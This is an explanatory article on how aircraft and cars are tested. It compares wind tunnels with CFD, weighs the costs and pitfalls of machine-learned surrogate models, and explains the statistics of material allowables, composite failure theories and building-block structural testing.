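Boeing planned more than 15,000 hours of wind-tunnel tests for the 787, equivalent to running one tunnel day and night for 1.7 years. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan estimate that testing a new wing with its flaps and controls takes about one year of round-the-clock tunnel use.

Most of these hours go to conditions other than cruise. Malik and Bushnell estimate that designing the cruise shape of a large airliner takes less than 20 per cent of the aerodynamic development effort. A tool that eliminated this effort would therefore make aerodynamic development at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times more productive.

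Much of the remaining wind-tunnel testing is done to build databases. Structural engineers need the forces on every part of the aircraft in every condition it may meet, and control engineers need to know how it responds to each movement of a rudder or spoiler. Tunnel tests for one programme produce 500,000 to 1,000,000 data points. Demand for accurate data has grown because designers need it to program modern control systems, which limit the pilot's commands and automatically move surfaces to reduce loads on the wing. Manufacturers also no longer build traditional prototypes of large airliners. They expect to certify and deliver the aircraft within a year of its first flight, so they have to find the problems before then.

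With this many points, a tunnel can be cheaper than a computer. Planning a test and building the model takes months, but once the fan is running, each further measurement costs little. A flow solver needs almost none of this preparation, but it needs a new calculation for every point. If one calculation took ten hours, half a million would take 5 million hours, and finishing them within a year would require about 570 running at all times. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan estimate that the tunnel becomes cheaper beyond a few hundred conditions. Faster computers will raise this limit, since it comes from the number of calculations rather than from physics.

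Accuracy is a separate obstacle. For take-off and landing, an airliner extends slats at the front of the wing and flaps at the back. Air passes through the gaps between these parts and the wing, the wake of each part runs over the next, and the flow often separates from the surface in places. Engineers have to test many settings, along with failures such as a flap that doesn't extend.

Wind-tunnel testing can take months even with modern software. Boeing began low-speed tests of the 777X at Farnborough in England on 5 December 2013, a month after launching the programme, and expected them to last about five months, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design. Engineers tried various slat and flap settings on a 4.22-metre-long model fitted with hundreds of pressure sensors. Boeing planned high-speed tests in Seattle for 2014 and did not expect to settle the configuration until 2015. The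 low-speed tests would therefore overlap with other design work, so replacing them with calculations might save less than five months.

Ice, noise and flutter (a vibration that can destroy a wing) need separate tests. Boeing can let ice build up on a part in its icing tunnel and make moulds of the resulting shapes. Carmakers have also kept building wind tunnels, especially to study wind noise.

### Predicting the stall

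A wing's lift grows as the wing tilts upwards, until so much of the airflow separates from its surface that the lift drops and the wing stalls. The maximum lift determines how slowly an aircraft can fly and so how much runway it needs. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics runs workshops in which many teams simulate the airflow around the same aircraft, to find out how well their programs predict stall and maximum lift.

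Simulation works well for cruising flight. At the fourth drag workshop, in 2009, all but a few programs agreed closely with tests in two NASA tunnels. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan still considered the programs too imprecise to rely on alone for drag, because a difference of 1 per cent matters to airlines. At the second high-lift workshop, in 2013, even the better group of programs overestimated maximum lift and the angle of attack at which it occurs.

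The same article reports that near the stall, one program with one mesh and one set of conditions could converge to several different answers, depending on the starting guess. Real wings can also have more than one flow pattern at the same angle, but over a much narrower range of angles, so some of the calculated answers were probably artefacts. A team that runs the case only once gets a fully converged result with no sign that other answers exist.

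Methods that resolve eddies have improved airflow predictions. At the fourth high-lift workshop, in 2022, RANS typically predicted too much separation on the outer wing at maximum lift, according to Tecplot's *Thoughts on the 4th High Lift Prediction Workshop* (2022). Cadence's *Insights on High Lift Prediction Using Current Generation CFD Technology* reports that hybrid and wall-modelled methods came closer to the tunnel data and predicted the outer-wing flow correctly, but not consistently. Both companies sell CFD software, though neither account is especially favourable to it.

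The fifth High Lift Prediction Workshop (2024) returned to a simple case, a body with a plain wing near maximum lift. There were no measurements for this case because it was meant to test whether the programs agreed. In the wall-modelled simulations, the place where the flow turned turbulent varied from team to team. The group that ran them thought a finer mesh might make the results converge, but could not tell whether they would converge on the correct answer. On a harder case from the series, with slats and flaps extended, *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) found significant errors near and beyond the stall with both a standard formula for the airflow next to the aircraft's surface and a machine-learned one.

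These results are behind the schedule set in 2014 by CFD Vision 2030, a study for NASA. *Turbulence Prediction in Aerospace CFD* (Spalart and Strelets, 2019) lists the study's milestones, including better turbulence models by 2018 and hybrid simulation of an aircraft with slats and flaps at flight Reynolds numbers by 2020. In 2025 NASA was still trying to predict maximum lift to within 5 per cent, which it regards as the accuracy of certification flight tests. Since lift grows with the square of speed, a 5 per cent error in maximum lift changes the predicted stalling speed by about 2.5 per cent, or 3 knots for an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots.

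Unreliable simulation seems to be causing more of the delay than limited computing power. Ashton, Batten and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid RANS/LES TFG*, credit faster hardware and wider access to it with helping to bring the industry near a turning point. In Aerospace America's *Collaboration Key to Advancing High-Confidence Design Analysis Tools for Safe, Efficient Aircraft*, Richard Wahls of NASA described a "pretty big step change" in confidence over five or six years. Both may well be right, but engineers can only gain confidence in simulations near stall by comparing them with measurements. Malik and Bushnell expected that developing better turbulence models would require more tunnel tests.

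### Calculation, tunnel or flight

For a conventional airliner, engineers now settle the cruise wing, engine position and fairings by calculation, then use the wind tunnel to confirm the complete design. They may skip the tunnel for a small change. Since 2004, the Boeing 737 has had small fins on its nose to reduce flow separation, and therefore noise, at the base of the windshield. Boeing designed them with CFD, did no aerodynamic tests, and measured the noise at the pilot's ear in flight. A mistake would have been cheap to correct, which probably matters as much here as the accuracy of the calculation.

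Engineers still use wind tunnels to measure maximum lift and the effects of large control movements and ice, and to build the large load databases. They calculate these cases first to discard poor designs and choose which points to measure. Some handling problems can't be settled until flight tests, because small changes in separated flow can determine whether an aircraft pitches acceptably, and neither CFD nor ordinary tunnel tests reproduce those changes well enough.

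The need for wind-tunnel tests also depends on how much the aircraft resembles earlier ones. Manufacturers have learned from decades of flights how to scale tunnel data for a tube-shaped body with wings. Malik and Bushnell warn that this experience may not carry over to a very different configuration, so a company designing an aircraft without a separate fuselage might need more tunnel and flight testing than Boeing needed for the 787, even with better software.

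## Replacing slow simulations with machine-learned models

A surrogate model can shorten the wait of about 30 hours for a detailed crash result. Engineers train the model, now usually a neural network, on the results of many earlier simulations. It then takes seconds or less to approximate the result a new simulation would give.

### How engineers build a surrogate

*Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (Nabian, Chavare and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chipmaker NVIDIA and General Motors, describes a machine-learned crash model for a simplified car body. The researchers varied the thickness of 33 front-end parts by up to 20 per cent and simulated 150 versions hitting a rigid barrier at 56 km/h. Each run took only about 10 minutes on General Motors' cluster, because the simulated car consisted of little besides the body and had a coarse 10 mm mesh.

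The network receives the undeformed mesh and the thickness at every node, and predicts where each node will move during the crash. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the solver's results. The team trained the network on 90 per cent of the runs and kept half of the rest for a final test on designs not used in training. The network predicted the displacements in these test runs fairly well, and took seconds on a single graphics processor. Its predictions of acceleration were much less accurate, a serious weakness because accelerations help engineers judge the danger to the occupants.

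Engineers then use the surrogate to search through many designs and check the best ones with the solver. They need this check because a search tends to pick designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. Suppose 1,000 designs all have the same drag, and the surrogate's errors are random with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The lowest predicted drag will then be about 6.5 per cent below the true value.

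*Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) describes such a process for styling the front of a car. The training data came from 1,800 simulations in which a detailed model of a leg hit a car made of springs and masses. These simulations are crude, but a model trained on them lets stylists compare ideas quickly, and engineers check the selected designs with detailed simulations.

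### When the training pays off

A surrogate saves computation only if

M × (c − s) > N × c + T

where N is the number of training runs, c the cost of one solver run, T the cost of training the network, s the cost of one prediction and M the number of later solver runs that the surrogate replaces. If training and prediction cost almost nothing, a surrogate that needed 500 training runs has to replace more than 500 later ones.

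Training can take a long time, though. Nabian and colleagues made 8,000 training passes through the data at about 110 seconds each, or ten days on eight high-end graphics processors. General Motors' cluster could have done nearly 1,500 more crash runs in that time. Ignoring the difference in hardware, the surrogate would have to replace about 1,600 runs to make up for both its training and the runs in its dataset, more than ten times the number in the dataset alone. If each run had taken 15 hours, as a full-car simulation can, ten days of training would equal only 16 runs, and the surrogate would have to replace only about 166. A network for a full car would probably take longer to train, but the comparison shows why surrogates make most sense for slow solvers.

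A surrogate may save waiting time long before it saves computation. Suppose an engineer wants to try 20 changes, each depending on the result of the last, and each simulation takes 30 hours. Simulating them all would take 25 days. A company that can run 50 simulations at once could instead finish 500 training runs in 12.5 days and train the surrogate in two more. The engineer could then try all 20 changes in an afternoon and check the final design with one 30-hour simulation. The work would finish about nine days earlier, despite using 25 times as much computing. If the company did the training runs before the engineer needed them, it would save nearly all 25 days.

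### Speed-ups and weak baselines

Published speed-ups often leave out the computing time needed to produce training data and train the network, and many come from comparisons with a weak baseline, meaning a solver that was slower than it needed to be. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and related fields. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, they judged that 60 (79 per cent) had used a weak baseline.

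They proposed two rules for comparing machine-learned models fairly with conventional solvers. The first is to compare them at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a conventional solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. As with a crash mesh, larger cells shorten the calculation, and doubling the cell size in a two-dimensional flow calculation often makes the solver about eight times faster. A learned model that is eight times faster but less accurate may therefore be no better than the same solver with larger cells. The second rule is to choose a conventional solver that is efficient for the problem at hand.

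McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten articles with stronger baselines, and in seven cases the conventional solver outperformed the network. The most cited article introduced the Fourier neural operator, a widely used type of network, and claimed it was up to 1,000 times faster than a solver on a 64 × 64 grid. A different method on a 7 × 7 grid was at least 100 times faster than that solver, so the network was at most about ten times faster than this method. McGreivy and Hakim also argue that researchers underreport failures, because only four of the 82 articles in the review reported that the network did worse.

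The review shows that a speed-up means little unless the accuracy of both methods is known. It doesn't show that surrogates for cars are useless, because the ten reruns mostly covered simple problems in one or two dimensions, for which an expert can often find a very fast solver. A 7 × 7 grid is too coarse to simulate the flow around a car.

Later work has tried to answer the criticism by counting all the computation involved. In *Breakeven complexity*, Zhang and Marwah (2026) calculate how many solutions a network must supply before it takes less computation overall than an equally accurate solver, including data and training. Their results suggest that networks become more worthwhile as problems get harder. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026) leaves training out of the comparison and still finds that conventional solvers are better when engineers need high accuracy, while networks are most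 competitive at low to moderate accuracy.

*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) gives a more sceptical assessment. It reports that in the main application of the Fourier neural operator article, the network is 440 times faster than the solver per prediction, but only about 1.5 times faster once data generation and training are included. Preparing the network took about two-thirds of the computing that the solver would have needed for the whole job. The review also reports that a finer mesh works against the surrogate when both methods must be equally accurate, so a network probably has an advantage only on some kinds of harder problem.

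Weak comparisons still appear in crash research. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) reports a prediction time of 2.6 seconds, against about 15 minutes for the reduced crash model that the network imitates, which is a speed-up of about 350 times. The article also gives a speed-up of up to 20,000 times, but that figure compares the network with a full-car simulation, which takes 10 to 15 hours.

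### Cars that resemble the training data

Surrogates for car aerodynamics have some of the largest public datasets. Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *CarBench*, compared eleven networks on a collection of 8,150 RANS simulations, using 1,154 cars for the test. They measured the relative error in surface pressure,

error = √(Σ(p_predicted − p_solver)²) / √(Σ p_solver²)

summed over points on the car. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a network that predicted zero everywhere would score 1. The best network scored 0.136.

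The test cars were new to the networks, but they came from the same eight basic shapes as the training cars. To see what happens with less familiar shapes, Elrefaie and colleagues also left out whole body styles. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, went further and tested networks on entirely different datasets. Both studies included a network design called Transolver:

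| Study | Training data | Test data | Transolver's pressure error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elrefaie and colleagues | All three body styles | New cars of the same styles | 0.15 |
| Elrefaie and colleagues | Estates and fastbacks | Notchbacks | 0.17 |
| Elrefaie and colleagues | Estates and notchbacks | Fastbacks | 0.49 |
| Nerrise and colleagues | Variants of one notchback | New variants of the same car | 0.04 |
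| Nerrise and colleagues | Variants of one notchback | Four other vehicle datasets | 0.73 to 1.04 |

The lowest error comes from the narrowest dataset. The highest errors are about as bad as predicting no pressure at all, but shape only partly explains them, because the four other datasets also used different solvers, scales and wind speeds. The fastback result may not be due to shape alone either, because leaving out the fastbacks also removed most of the training data.

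Nerrise and colleagues then trained the networks further on ten simulations from each new dataset. Transolver's error fell to between 0.10 and 0.26, but its earlier training did not help much. Across all the networks, training from scratch on the same ten runs gave better results in 23 of 40 comparisons. The extra training also raised Transolver's error on the original car from 0.04 to between 0.27 and 0.41, though mixing old simulations into the new training prevented most of this loss. A company that moves to a very different design should still expect to pay for a new set of training runs and restart the break-even count.

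The speed figures also need careful reading, because they depend on how many points the network covers. Transolver takes about 30 milliseconds for 10,000 points on a car's surface, but networks of this family need 1.2 to 1.9 seconds for all of the roughly 455,000 points in the solver's mesh. Compared with a solver run of one hour, that would be a speed-up of 120,000 for the 10,000 points and 2,000 to 3,000 for the full mesh. Either is fast enough for a designer. *CarBench* did not test drag, though, and a pressure error of 0.15 could cause a small or large error in drag, depending on where on the car it occurs.

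Crash datasets are smaller and cover less variety. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) simulated 825 frontal crashes of two passenger cars and a pickup truck, changing only the impact speed and the thickness of two groups of parts. On new runs of the same vehicles, its best network had a root-mean-square error in node position of 22 mm for a Toyota Yaris, 33 mm for a Dodge Neon and 62 mm for a Chevrolet Silverado, which had only 75 runs. These averages include parts of the vehicle that hardly deform, so the errors in the crumpling front are probably larger.

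### Rare events and inherited errors

Even within the training range, a surrogate can fail where a small design change has a large effect. Suppose two cars are nearly identical, but a rail folds 100 mm to the left in one and 100 mm to the right in the other. For a design halfway between them, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is zero, meaning the rail stays straight, which it does in neither car.

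Fracture causes the same problem and is also rare. If a pillar tears in 5 of 500 training runs, a network that never predicts a tear is right 99 per cent of the time. Engineers can add runs near the designs that tear, but they first have to find those designs with the solver. The network of Nabian and colleagues does not represent fracture. It would have to remove nodes and connections from the mesh as the metal breaks, which they expect to be a significant challenge. The network also gives no measure of confidence, so an engineer cannot tell from its output whether a design is too unlike the training runs for the prediction to be useful.

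Other errors come from the solver. Elrefaie and colleagues compared their Yaris simulations with physical tests, in which the peak force on the wall was about 550 kilonewtons. Their detailed model overestimated this peak by about 15 per cent. The coarser model, which they used to generate the training data, gave 655 kilonewtons, or 19 per cent too much. A surrogate that reproduced those forces perfectly would also be 19 per cent too high, and testing it against more runs of the same solver would not reveal the error. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) points out that such networks are usually tested on how well they match the solver, not on how well they match reality.

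The thesis *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) found that a network can sometimes be more accurate than the solver that produced its training data. This finding concerns numerical errors, which verification is meant to catch. If an engineer has entered the wrong strength for a weld, the network can't learn the right one from the simulated data.

### BMW's crash archive

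BMW already has a very large number of crash simulations, so it could train a network without running new ones. In 2026 it announced a partnership with the French company Mistral AI to build what the partners call Large Industry Models, AI systems trained on engineering and simulation data. Fischer's press release, *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*, lists better quality, accuracy and speed as the aims but includes no figures.

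According to BMW Group, the model can identify where a structure absorbs energy, how materials behave under stress and which anomalies engineers should examine. The company describes it as a copilot for its engineers that will not replace them. This sounds more like a tool for interpreting finished simulations than a surrogate that replaces them. It could still save time, since engineers have thousands of runs to interpret each week, but each run would still take 30 hours.

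An archive of past simulations can also contain errors. For example, BMW's crash models once left out fracture, and a network trained on uncorrected runs from that period may repeat the error.

### Learning from measurements

A surrogate built from simulations speeds up the simulated part of development. Engineers can compare many more designs before they build one, and may need fewer prototypes if the first is better. But the surrogate adds no knowledge of the physical world. If the solver is wrong about how a new joint breaks, engineers will still need a physical test to discover the error, however many designs they have compared.

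Training a model on measurements can add such knowledge. In 2019, BMW's crash engineers began working with the software company Monolith to predict the force on a passenger's tibia from existing crash data. WardsAuto reports that the predictions were accurate for several types of crash, but doesn't give error figures or the share of the data that came from physical tests.

Measured data are expensive. Elrefaie and colleagues cite a 2010 statement by Toyota that it ran more than 1,600 crash tests a year, each costing about $30,000 and taking 11 working days to plan and carry out. At those rates, 500 tests would cost $15 million, presumably excluding the cars, and use almost four months of Toyota's test capacity. A physical test yields much less data than a simulation, because it produces film and readings from a limited number of sensors, while a solver calculates the position of every node.

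A large carmaker collects such data anyway and could use them to predict a few important quantities for cars similar to its past ones. The data are less useful for something new. If engineers want to use an alloy that no one has tested, they can't get its strength from a solver or a network until someone breaks samples of it.

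## Measuring how strong a material is

A laboratory measures the strength of a new alloy or composite by cutting it into small standard specimens, called coupons, and pulling or squeezing each one until it breaks. The coupons break at different loads, even if they come from the same sheet, but an engineer who simulates a wing usually enters a single number for the strength. That number, called the material allowable, is the strength a designer may assume, and it is set statistically from test results.

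Designers need a strength value low enough that nearly all the material in the finished aircraft is stronger. They are not allowed to use the average, because about half the material would be weaker than that.

### A-basis and B-basis

In the United States, 14 CFR 25.613, *Material strength properties and material design values*, governs the material strengths that designers of large airliners may assume. If a single part ends up carrying the load, and its failure would cause the component to lose structural integrity, the designer must use a strength that 99 per cent of the material will exceed, with 95 per cent confidence. If other parts would safely take over the load, 90 per cent is enough, also with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers call the 99 per cent value A-basis and the 90 per cent value B-basis. A lug that alone holds up an engine would need an A-basis value, while a skin panel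 with a dozen stiffeners behind it could use a B-basis value.

The 95 per cent confidence level allows for luck in the choice of coupons. If a company repeated the test programme 100 times with new coupons, it should get a low enough value about 95 times.

A company may use a higher value if it tests a specimen of each item before use and finds it strong enough. This could make sense for a few critical forgings, but it would hardly be practical for every sheet of skin.

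### Calculating an allowable

The usual calculation subtracts a multiple of the scatter from the average:

allowable = mean − k × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the coupon strengths, and k is a tolerance factor that depends on the number of coupons. The Department of Defense's *Composite Materials Handbook* (2002) has tables of k for strengths that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its successor is CMH-17's *Composite Materials Handbook* (2022).

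Suppose 30 coupons have an average strength of 600 megapascals (MPa) and a standard deviation of 30 MPa. The factors are 1.778 for B-basis and 3.064 for A-basis, so

B-basis = 600 − 1.778 × 30 = 547 MPa

A-basis = 600 − 3.064 × 30 = 508 MPa

With fewer coupons, the same average and scatter give lower allowables:

| Coupons | k for B-basis | k for A-basis | B-basis (MPa) | A-basis (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
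| 5 | 3.408 | 5.741 | 498 | 428 |
| 10 | 2.355 | 3.981 | 529 | 481 |
| 30 | 1.778 | 3.064 | 547 | 508 |
| 100 | 1.527 | 2.684 | 554 | 519 |
| Unlimited | 1.282 | 2.326 | 562 | 530 |

The material is equally strong in every row, but with fewer coupons the engineer knows less about its strength and has to make the part thicker to compensate. If A-basis strength determines the thickness, a part designed from ten coupons has to be almost 6 per cent thicker than one designed from 30. Going from 30 coupons to 100 reduces the thickness by only another 2 per cent.

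A company can therefore do less testing if it accepts extra weight. Extra weight is expensive in an aircraft, which has to lift it on every flight. A company that builds robots for its own factories could probably accept the weight more easily and test fewer coupons.

### Where 29 and 299 come from

Strengths do not always follow a bell curve, and assuming the wrong distribution causes the most error at the low end, where the A-basis value lies. With enough coupons, engineers can avoid assuming a distribution and use the strength of the weakest coupon as the allowable.

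For B-basis, consider the true strength that 90 per cent of the material exceeds. Each coupon has a 90 per cent chance of being stronger than this, so the chance that all n coupons are stronger is 0.90^n. Only then would the weakest coupon give too high an allowable. For 95 per cent confidence, the chance of this must be no more than 5 per cent:

0.90^n ≤ 0.05

Since 0.90^28 is 0.052 and 0.90^29 is 0.047, the laboratory needs 29 coupons. For A-basis the condition is 0.99^n ≤ 0.05. With 298 coupons the chance is 0.05004, so the laboratory needs 299. If the engineer uses the second-weakest coupon instead, the laboratory needs 46 coupons for B-basis and 473 for A-basis.

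A robotic laboratory could break 299 coupons faster than a laboratory run by people, but it couldn't get the same confidence from 150 coupons without assuming something about how the material's strength is distributed.

### Why the coupons must come from several batches

These calculations assume that the coupons are a fair sample of everything the factory will make. Thirty coupons from one batch show how much the material varies within that batch, but the next batch may be weaker throughout.

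An aircraft composite usually consists of carbon fibres in a plastic resin. Workers or machines stack sheets of fibre already soaked in resin, called prepreg, and cure the stack with heat and pressure. The fibres, resin, stacking and curing can all vary. For the allowables in its handbook, the Department of Defense required at least 30 coupons from at least five batches for each property, direction and environment. The first five batches had to use different lots of fibre and resin, and the coupons had to come from panels cured in at least two separate runs.

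Chavez-Salas and Castillo (2025), in *Toray 3960 T1100GC 24K 71E Unidirectional Prepreg at 192 gsm & 33.5%*, analysed tests of a carbon-fibre prepreg from the Japanese company Toray. The strengths below are for pulling along the fibres, converted to MPa, with allowables calculated from the measured scatter:

| | Dry, 21°C | Wet, 121°C |
|---|---|---|
| Coupons | 60 | 67 |
| Batches | 5 | 5 |
| Average strength (MPa) | 3,776 | 3,376 |
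| B-basis (MPa) | 3,391 | 2,515 |
| A-basis (MPa) | 3,120 | 1,921 |

The average was 11 per cent lower in the hot, wet tests, but the A-basis value was 38 per cent lower. Much of the difference is due to variation between batches. If the 67 hot, wet coupons had behaved like one uniform sample, the simple formula would have given an A-basis value of about 2,670 MPa. Because they did not, Chavez-Salas and Castillo used a method that also accounts for the number of batches, which was only five.

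Even five batches tend to vary less than material from years of production, because suppliers usually make all the material for such a programme within two or three weeks, sometimes from the same lots of raw ingredients. Engineers can correct for this by increasing a low measured scatter. If the standard deviation is between 4 and 8 per cent of the mean, they halve the percentage and add 4 points. In the earlier example, 30 MPa is 5 per cent of 600, which becomes 6.5 per cent, or 39 MPa. The B-basis value then falls from 547 to 531 MPa and the A-basis value from 508 to 481 MPa. Both are close to the values that ten coupons gave without the correction.

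The company can go back to using the measured scatter once it has tested about 8 to 15 production batches. Breaking more coupons from the first batches would not replace testing more batches, because the engineers need to know how strong future batches will be.

### Hot, cold, wet, drilled and damaged

The US rule also requires designers to allow for temperature and moisture where these have a significant effect. Resin absorbs water from humid air, and a wet composite loses strength faster than a dry one as it gets hotter. The loss is greatest under loads that depend on the resin. In the Toray tests, wet coupons at 121°C had on average 11 per cent less tension strength along the fibres than dry coupons at room temperature. They had 33 per cent less compression strength along the fibres and 63 per cent less tension strength across them. Even in the dry coupons at room temperature, tension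 strength across the fibres was only about 68 MPa, less than a fiftieth of the strength along them.

Cold can weaken properties that depend on the fibres, so the laboratory also tested at −54°C. A material that does well in one of these conditions may do badly in another, and an aircraft can go from a hot, humid runway to very cold air within an hour.

An aircraft structure also has bolt holes, which concentrate stress. Mechanics sometimes drop tools on the structure, and the blow can separate the layers inside a composite while barely marking the surface. Laboratories therefore test plates with holes, both with and without bolts in them, and strike other plates before compressing them. They repeat many of these tests on several layups, which are stacks of layers with different shares of fibres in each direction.

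The Toray programme had 35 groups of tests, each for one kind of test and layup, and most covered several temperatures. The tests of tension strength along the fibres used 296 coupons. Metals need fewer combinations. The military handbook for metals required at least 100 tension coupons, but engineers could estimate several other strengths from small samples, using the ratio of each to the tension strength. A B-basis programme for a composite often needs more coupons in total than a metal one, even though each value needs only 30.

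Preparing the wet coupons can take longer than breaking them, because a composite needs weeks or months in humid air to absorb a significant amount of water. Warmer air speeds this up, and one material took five times as long to absorb 1 per cent moisture when the temperature was 33°C lower. But the laboratory can't use pressurised steam, because the coupons would absorb more water than they would in humid air.

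If the laboratory prepares all the coupons together, they can absorb moisture at the same time, so the programme waits only once. More testing machines would not shorten that wait. Damage that builds up over years of use needs separate tests.

### Sharing the results

Much of a composite's strength depends on how the factory cures it, so a company that buys the same prepreg as its competitor may end up with a weaker material. Traditionally, each aircraft company ran its own tests on each composite and kept the data secret. Several companies could therefore pay for nearly the same tests, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) often had to supervise each company's test programme.

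NASA began developing a shared database for small aircraft in 1995. According to Ng and Tomblin (2017), NASA set up the National Center for Advanced Materials Performance (NCAMP) in 2005 to extend the approach to the whole aerospace industry. NCAMP, at Wichita State University, publishes allowables together with specifications for making the material. Independent inspectors check the panels and coupons, and an independent engineer witnesses some of the tests. *Acceptance of Composite Specifications and Design Values Developed using the NCAMP Process* (Hempe and Freisthler, 2010) sets out the FAA's policy on using these data. The European Aviation Safety Agency also accepts them, subject to its normal reviews (AviationPros, *European Aviation Safety Agency Announces Acceptance of NCAMP Material Certification Process*, 2014). The database contains more than 25 composites, according to CompositesWorld's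 *Material equivalence testing in shared composites databases*.

A company that wants to use one of these materials must show that it can reproduce the original properties. It usually makes panels from a single batch and compares their strength statistically with the published results. Qualifying a new material requires running the full test programme and writing the specifications. Ng and Tomblin estimate that the smaller programme often costs 10 to 15 per cent as much. If ten companies use the same material, one full qualification and nine smaller programmes cost about as much as two full qualifications, rather than ten.

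The smaller programme is suitable only for minor changes. Composites that cure without an autoclave (a pressurised oven) may turn out differently in Denver than at sea level because the air pressure is lower, so a company that moves production there has to test for this. A major change may require a new set of allowables. If an AI system proposed a new resin or a much faster cure, the company could expect to run new coupon tests before using it in an aircraft.

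The database also covers only allowables for particular layups and conditions, so the company usually has to run more tests for its own structure.

The dates on the Toray documents give a rough idea of how long a full qualification can take. The specification for making the panels dates from September 2020, and Chavez-Salas and Castillo first issued their report in February 2025, almost four and a half years later. Paperwork and waiting for funding may account for much of that time, and NCAMP may first have written the specification for a related material. But the interval leaves out earlier development, because NCAMP wants the material and process to be mature before a qualification begins. For a new material, this usually means making and cutting up trial panels of about 3 by 4 feet with curves, stiffeners and changes in thickness.

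### Predicting when a composite breaks

Engineers could skip many of these tests if they could reliably calculate a composite's strength. This is hard because composites fail in several ways. Fibres can snap when pulled or buckle when squeezed, the resin between them can crack, and the layers can separate. One kind of damage can also cause another.

The World-Wide Failure Exercise tested how well theories could predict these failures. *A Critique of the World Wide Failure Exercise*, by the simulation software company ESRD, dates the first exercise to 1996–2004 and the second to 2007–2013. The first covered composites under two-dimensional stresses, such as those in a flat plate pulled or squeezed along its length and width. It compared 19 failure criteria, which are rules for deciding which combinations of stress will break the material. The criteria's originators described their methods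 and compared the predictions with experiments. *Progress in failure criteria for polymer matrix composites*, by the organisers Kaddour and Hinton, reports that the criteria disagree in several areas.

The second exercise added three-dimensional stresses and compared 12 theories. Participants submitted predictions before seeing the test results and could then revise their theories. Christensen, in *The World Wide Failure Exercise II*, examined the revised predictions and found that each theory was right in some cases and wrong in others, and that none was clearly better than the rest. A designer with an untested material has no test results to use for revision, so the revised predictions probably overstate how accurate the theories would be for that designer.

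The worst disagreement was about composites under pressure from several sides. For some of these cases, six theories predicted that the material would survive any pressure, while the other six always predicted a limit. At least six theories must have been wrong about something basic. Christensen calculated that a composite would fail at roughly two to four times the pressure it can take when pressed from one side, across the fibres. The four theories that the organisers ranked as best matching the data all predicted unlimited or nearly unlimited strength in some of the cases.

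Christensen has a personal interest in the outcome because the exercise included his own theory, although he had declined to take part. The organisers moved it from sixth to eleventh place when they added their own judgement to the scores. His objection to unlimited strength is convincing regardless of the ranking, but it matters less for thin aircraft skins, which rarely experience such high pressure from all sides. The disagreements in the first exercise are more relevant to them.

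He also points out that some theories need 60 or 70 input values. A theory with that many adjustable values can fit almost any set of data, and someone has to measure them for each new material. According to Christensen, well-regarded measurements of composite strength can differ by 50 or even 100 per cent, and the exercise gave no error ranges for its data, so some of the theories' apparent errors may come from the tests.

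### Computed allowables

Several research groups are trying to calculate allowables directly. They build a finite element model of a coupon and run it many times, varying the fibre strength, resin strength and layer angles as they would vary in production. They then calculate a "virtual" A-basis or B-basis value from the simulated strengths, as they would from test results. A surrogate model can make thousands of runs practical.

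This solves the problem of small samples, but only for the simulated material. Suppose the real material has an average strength of 600 MPa and a standard deviation of 30 MPa, and the model gets the scatter right but overestimates the average by 5 per cent. With unlimited runs, the virtual B-basis value is 630 − 1.282 × 30, or about 592 MPa. About 39 per cent of the real material would be weaker than this, instead of the intended 10 per cent. Testing even a modest number of real coupons would probably reveal the mistake. The engineers also need measurements of how much the fibres, resin and angles vary, which nobody has yet for a new factory.

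The US rule requires strength values to be based on enough tests of the material, so an allowable from simulation alone would probably not satisfy it. Calculation can still reduce the number of tests. Engineers in the Toray programme squeezed plates with fibres in two directions, then used the stiffness of the layers to calculate the compression strength of a single layer along its fibres. The Department of Defense handbook also describes statistical methods that combine results from different temperatures and can sometimes give A-basis values from about as many coupons as B-basis values used to need.

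Computed allowables are most promising for new layups of a material that laboratories have already tested thoroughly. If tests on three layups let engineers calculate nine more, the company avoids three-quarters of the coupon tests on layups. It saves a smaller share of the time, because it still has to wait for several batches of material and for coupons to absorb moisture before the wet tests.

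## Testing from small specimens up to the whole structure

Coupon tests measure the strength of a material, but a wing may break at a bolt, at the edge of an access hole or where a stiffener ends, and a plain flat coupon has none of these features. Aircraft makers therefore test larger and larger pieces of the structure, and fewer of each, until they load a complete airframe. Engineers call this the building-block approach and draw it as a pyramid. According to CompositesWorld's *Accelerating materials insertion*, it began around the 1950s as a way to save money, because manufacturers no longer had to test every part of every structure.

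### From a strip of material to an airframe

| Level | Example from a composite wing | Typical number of specimens | What engineers want to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon | Flat strip of skin material | 1,500 to 3,000 per material | How strong the material is and how much it varies |
| Element | One bolted joint | About 100 per type of joint | How the joint breaks |
| Detail | Rib with a cut-out, splice between skins | About 250 | How stress concentrates around openings and splices |
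| Subcomponent | Skin panel with several stiffeners | About 50 | How load shifts after buckling or damage |
| Component | Wing box | One or two | How the assembly bends and twists |
| Complete structure | Airframe with both wings | Two | Whether the calculated loads and strength are right |

These figures come from several programmes. Carl Rousseau, a stress analyst at Lockheed Martin, gave CompositesWorld the numbers for coupons and airframes. The figure for elements is the sum of the tests listed for one joint in a business aircraft in *Building Block Approach for Composite Structures*, a chapter of the US military handbook MIL-HDBK-3F. The figures for details and subcomponents come from the tail of the Boeing 777, which has skins, ribs and spars (lengthwise beams) like a small wing. The handbook counts all of these tail tests as subcomponent tests, because companies divide the levels differently.

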